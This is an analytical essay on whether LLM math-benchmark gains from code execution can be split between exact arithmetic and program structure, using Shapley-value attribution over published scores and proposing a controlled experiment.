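Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers below 10,000 are divisible by 7 and have digits that add up to 10. A model using the calculator pattern would look for a counting argument and use Python for the sums. A model using the algorithmic pattern would write a loop that tests every number, so it wouldn't need the argument. The second approach gains from search and iteration, even though its arithmetic is easy.

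Checking is common too, but it helps only if the check is independent of the original reasoning. Cheng and colleagues describe a counting problem in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 2420/32 = 75.625 in prose, which is impossible for a count. It then ran a program with the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded the result down, which hid the problem, and the model answered 75 instead of 88. Hwang and colleagues identify a related failure in which a model makes an arithmetic mistake in prose and copies the wrong number into its code.

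Payoungkhamdee and colleagues linked checking and revising to stronger models. They used another language model to count how often each appeared in solutions to symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, checked its results in at least 96% of responses, and revised a failed approach in 44%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.2% and revised a failed approach in only 9% of responses, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3% and did so in only 7%.

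These habits may accompany success without causing it. When the researchers added more of them to the training examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average on three math benchmarks after reinforcement learning rose from 44.7% to 49.5%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 74.0% to 65.6%. The percentages for these habits also count responses, not pieces of code, so they don't show how much of the code was for checking and how much was for the original calculation.

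### Long numbers and long reasoning

Exact arithmetic still limits strong models when the numbers are long and the models answer with little or no reasoning. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested models from early 2026 on Number Cookbook without an interpreter. The benchmark covers basic tasks, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and picking out digits, with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation.

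| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Extended thinking raised Gemini's score on longer numbers by 21.6 points but lowered its score on shorter numbers by 6.1 points. The improvement was about three times as large on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, as on tasks that involve recognizing or comparing numbers. Extended thinking also used about 21 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), an average of 6,247 per question instead of 293.

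For a reasoning model, an interpreter may shorten the output more than it reduces errors. The model can work through a long multiplication digit by digit, as o3-mini may have done on seven-digit word problems, but the same calculation takes only one line of Python.

It is harder to say how often arithmetic still causes wrong answers in realistic problems. Ni also tested *GSM-Symbolic*, but Gemini 3 with minimal thinking scored only 26.4%, far below what much weaker models achieve on similar problems, so the low score seems more likely to come from a fault in the prompt or grading than from arithmetic errors. The competition studies don't separate arithmetic errors from other errors or test a calculator alone. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* already pairs a calculator-style solution with a program-style solution for each training problem. Training one reasoning model on the calculator-style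 solutions, another on the program-style solutions, and a third on prose solutions would show how much of an interpreter's benefit a calculator could still provide.

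## Can the gain be divided into two shares at all?

The gain can always be divided arithmetically, but the published scores don't give a meaningful division. Executed programs beat prose by 8.5 points on GSM8K. The outside tool's share of that gain is 2.3 points if the calculation adds the tool first, but 26.6 if it adds program structure first. Averaging the two orders gives structure a negative share. Part of the problem is that the tool is a calculator when the model writes prose but a full interpreter when it writes a program.

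### Two causes and four scores

Dividing a gain between two causes takes four scores: one with neither cause, one with each cause alone, and one with both.

| | No outside tool | Outside tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Neither | Tool alone |
| Program | Structure alone | Both |

If the two effects simply add up, the gain from both equals the sum of the separate gains. Any difference is called the interaction:

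interaction = both − tool alone − structure alone + neither

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems in prose. Exact arithmetic alone would fix 6 of the remaining problems, and better structure alone would fix 3. Another 4 answers contain both a wrong sum and a wrong expression, so they need both changes. Together the changes would fix 13 problems, including the 4 that make up the interaction.

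Nothing about the model determines which change should be credited with those 4 problems, so they go to whichever is added second. Adding the tool first credits it with 6 problems and structure with 7, while adding structure first credits structure with 3 and the tool with 10.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a standard solution in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The Shapley value averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could join. Here the tool gets (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 and structure gets (3 + 7) / 2 = 5, which add up to 13. With two causes, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, among them that the shares add up to the whole gain and that a cause which never changes the score gets nothing. Those are good reasons to share money this way, but dividing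 the 4 problems equally is still a convention rather than a finding about them.

### The division on GSM8K

The GSM8K table requires scores from two papers. Chen and colleagues report Codex's scores for prose, prose with a calculator, and executed programs. The score for programs without a tool comes from Li and colleagues, who had text-davinci-003 trace its own programs line by line.

| | No outside tool | Outside tool |
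|---|---|---|
| Prose | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| Program | 45 | 71.6 |

| Order | Tool | Structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 2.3 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Structure first | 26.6 | −18.1 | 8.5 |
| Average | 14.5 | −6.0 | 8.5 |

On average, the tool contributes about 170% of the gain and structure about −70%. The interaction is 24.3 points, nearly three times the gain. Gao and colleagues got 23.2% when Codex stated the answer straight after its program. Using that figure makes the averages more extreme, at about 25.4 points for the tool and −16.9 for structure.

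These scores come from different papers and models, so the calculation illustrates the logic but isn't an estimate. The negative share reflects how badly these models traced their own code, and doesn't mean that writing a program hurts when Python runs it.

The effect of tracing is easy to see if x stands for the score without an interpreter:

tool's average = (2.3 + 71.6 − x) / 2

With the same calculator, programs and interpreter, each one-point improvement in the model's tracing accuracy moves half a point from the tool's average to structure's. If the model traced programs as accurately as it reasoned in prose, x would be 63.1, and the averages would be 5.4 for the tool and 3.1 for structure. If it traced them perfectly, the averages would be about 1.2 and 7.4.

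Using a single model would not solve this. Li and colleagues' scores for text-davinci-003 are 63 in prose, 45 with traced programs and 71 with Python, so only the calculator score is missing. If a calculator added nothing, the average would be 13 points for the tool and −5 for structure. If it recovered the entire 8-point gain, the averages would be 17 and −9. Each average differs by only 4 points between the two cases because the tracing score affects them much more.

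The tracing score was also low with a different prompt. When Li and colleagues used examples from unrelated tasks, the model scored 55 in prose, 41 when it traced its programs and 60 with Python. If structure is added first, it would again account for a large loss, 14 points, and the tool for a gain of 19.

### Two different tools in one table

The table has a deeper fault that would remain even if every score came from one model. A calculator only does arithmetic, but an interpreter also stores values, runs loops and solves equations. If the calculation adds the tool first, these extra abilities arrive with the program and count as structure. If it adds structure first, they arrive with the interpreter and count as part of the tool.

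Suppose that all the effects simply add up and that the calculator never misses an error. Let A be the gain from exact arithmetic, X the gain from the rest of execution, S the gain from program structure, and T the loss when a model has to trace its own code instead of reasoning in prose. Then:

A = 65.4 − 63.1 = 2.3

X + S = 71.6 − 65.4 = 6.2

S − T = 45 − 63.1 = −18.1

Structure's share is X + S in one order and S − T in the other. The difference, X + T, is 24.3 points, which equals the interaction. So a large interaction can appear in the table even when the causes don't interact.

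There are also four unknowns and only three equations. In one solution, structure adds nothing, the rest of execution adds 6.2 points, and tracing subtracts 18.1. In another, structure adds 6.2 points, the rest of execution adds nothing, and tracing subtracts 24.3. Both fit the scores exactly, so the scores don't determine whether structure helps. The real calculator also missed errors, which adds a fifth unknown.

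A calculator could work in both rows, but an interpreter can't, because Python can't run prose. Shrestha and colleagues came close to using an interpreter in both when they had GPT-4o translate finished prose into Python, but the translation adds the program structure that the prose row is supposed to lack.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

One model would have to solve the same problems under several conditions that differ by one change at a time. Suppose a shop receives 48 boxes of 125 pens, sells 1,750 pens, and packs the rest into bags of 25. The first step gives 6,000 pens. The table shows how the model would carry out the second step under each condition.

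| Condition | What the model writes | What does the sum | What keeps track of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | That leaves 6000 − 1750 = 4250 pens | Model | Model |
| Prose with calculator | That leaves 6000 − 1750 = | Calculator | Model |
| Named prose with calculator | `pens_left` is 6000 − 1750 = | Calculator | Model |
| Traced program with calculator | `pens_left = total_pens - 1750`, then 6000 − 1750 = | Calculator | Model |
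| Executed program | `pens_left = total_pens - 1750` | Interpreter | Interpreter |

Comparing prose solutions written with and without a calculator isolates the effect of exact arithmetic. The calculator has to return each result before the model continues, as in the models that Kadlčík and colleagues trained. GSM8K suits this comparison because its solutions already mark the calculations, and deleting the marks leaves ordinary sentences, so both conditions can use the same wording. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some calculations are unmarked, so someone would need to add the missing marks first.

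Adding names to the prose when the arithmetic is already exact shows what naming the quantities contributes. Repeating the test with labels such as `q1` would separate the benefit of a meaningful name from the benefit of having any label.

Comparing **named prose with the traced program** tests the remaining effect of writing in code. In the traced program, the model writes `total_pens`, keeps track of its value, 6,000, and passes 6000 − 1750 to the calculator. The model should receive each value right after writing the line, as in prose, to minimize the difficulty that tracing adds.

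**Comparing the traced program with the executed program** isolates everything the interpreter does apart from arithmetic. Both conditions should use identical programs, as in Tong and colleagues' test of simulated code. If the programs contain no loops or equation solvers, the conditions differ only in whether the model or the interpreter stores and looks up the values.

In *PAL*, the model never sees an intermediate result. Gao and colleagues mention that Python could run each part of the program as the model writes it and return the result, but they chose the simpler method of running the program once it is finished. For this comparison, the program needs to be run in parts, so that the model has the same information as in the other conditions and could notice when a result makes no sense.

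A sixth condition, in which the model traces the program without a calculator, would complete a two-by-two table of prose and traced programs, each with and without the same calculator. If the effects simply add up, the calculator contributes A for both prose and programs, and the program contributes S − T with or without the calculator, so the interaction is zero. Any interaction in the results would therefore show that the effects don't simply add up. The table still couldn't separate S from T, so it matters to make tracing as easy as possible.

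### Keeping everything else equal

Every condition should use the same problems in its prompts or training data and allow the same number of tokens for the answer. Liu and Ran trained their prose and Lean models on the same questions, but in the main experiment they allowed at most 256 tokens for prose and 384 for Lean. Long multiplication takes many tokens in prose, so the lower limit could have reduced the number of correct prose answers. Liu and Ran describe their test as a comparison of complete configurations, and it doesn't separate the form of the solution from its execution.

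The experiment would also need many problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If two conditions disagree on 10% of them, or about 132, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √132 / 1,319 = 1.7 points

Splitting a gain of 8.5 points into four steps leaves about 2 points for each, barely more than that margin. A larger gain, such as the 56 points on Liu and Ran's six-digit problems, would be easier to divide.

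Their benchmark would also help check the labels, because it varies the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. If the calculator comparison isolates arithmetic, its gain should grow as the numbers get longer. If the last comparison isolates the storage of values, its gain should grow mainly with the number of operations.

### The nearest thing to a complete table

*Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning* (Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to filling all four cells with one base model, LLaMa-2-Chat-7B. (This is Silin Gao, not the Luyu Gao of *PAL*.) Gao and colleagues trained the model to write prose with placeholders where the results would go. For the pens problem, it would write something like `[48 * 125 = y1]`, then `[y1 - 1750 = y2]`, then `[y2 / 25 = y3]`. After the model finishes, the SymPy library solves all the equations together.

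They compared this with ordinary prose and with prose that uses a calculator, training the model on worked solutions in both cases. They also tested the placeholders without SymPy by training a second copy of the language model to solve the equations. The last two columns here are Shapley averages calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | Prose | Prose with calculator | Placeholders, no tool | Placeholders with solver | Tool's average | Placeholders' average |
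|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| SVAMP | 46.9 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| MAWPS | 73.4 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 82.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

These averages are far more reasonable than the earlier ones for GSM8K, because replacing the solver with a language model lowered scores by only 3 to 5 points. But the tool's share of the gain is two-thirds on GSM8K and only about a quarter on SVAMP. Its share also still depends on the order in which the parts are added. On GSM8K, the tool contributes 0.6 points if it is added first and 3.3 if it is added second. The 0.6-point gain is a net of only 8 problems, so it could easily be due to chance.

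The placeholders alone added 4.6 points on SVAMP and 4.0 on MAWPS, but made almost no difference on GSM8K. The two gains are some of the better evidence that structure can help without an exact tool. Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues suggest that the variables help the model plan several steps. The benefit can't come from meaningful names, since `y1` describes nothing. However, a separate model did the calculating, so part of the improvement may come from splitting the work between two specialized models.

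Human reviewers also read answers to 200 of the GSM8K problems. They found arithmetic errors in 25.2% of the ordinary prose answers and reasoning errors in 67.8%. They found no arithmetic errors in the answers with placeholders and the solver, yet accuracy across the whole benchmark rose by only 2.9 points. This is probably because most of the answers with bad arithmetic were also badly reasoned, so fixing the arithmetic didn't make them correct. Like the 4 problems that needed both changes, this is a real interaction that no choice of tool would remove.

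The division changes with model size, too. On SVAMP, the calculator recovered 0.7 of the 7.3 points gained by the 7-billion-parameter model, but 2.8 of the 3.0 gained by the 70-billion-parameter model. The division also depends on how the model produces its final answer. When the smaller model took the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K, the calculator's contribution became negative. The model scored 39.1% in prose, 35.3% with the calculator, and 40.8% with placeholders and the solver.

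This experiment has a milder form of the same fault as the table that combined scores from two papers. The calculator does one sum at a time as the model writes, whereas the solver also carries values from one equation to the next. The placeholders are also not a program, and the study ran no programs to compare them with.

### Which conditions have been tested together

Several other studies have tested two or three of the conditions on one model.

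| Study | Prose | Prose with calculator | Program traced by the model alone | Executed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Corrections after the model finished | No | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues (*PAL*) | Yes | No | Final answer only | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
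| Jie and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, with and without meaningful names |
| Liu and Ran | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of them includes a condition in which the model traces a program itself and uses a calculator for the arithmetic. That condition would separate arithmetic from the rest of execution. Li and colleagues' software could probably provide it with modest changes, because in their main method Python and the model already update the same record of the variables. For this test, the model would keep that record and choose the next line to run, and Python would only evaluate numerical expressions.
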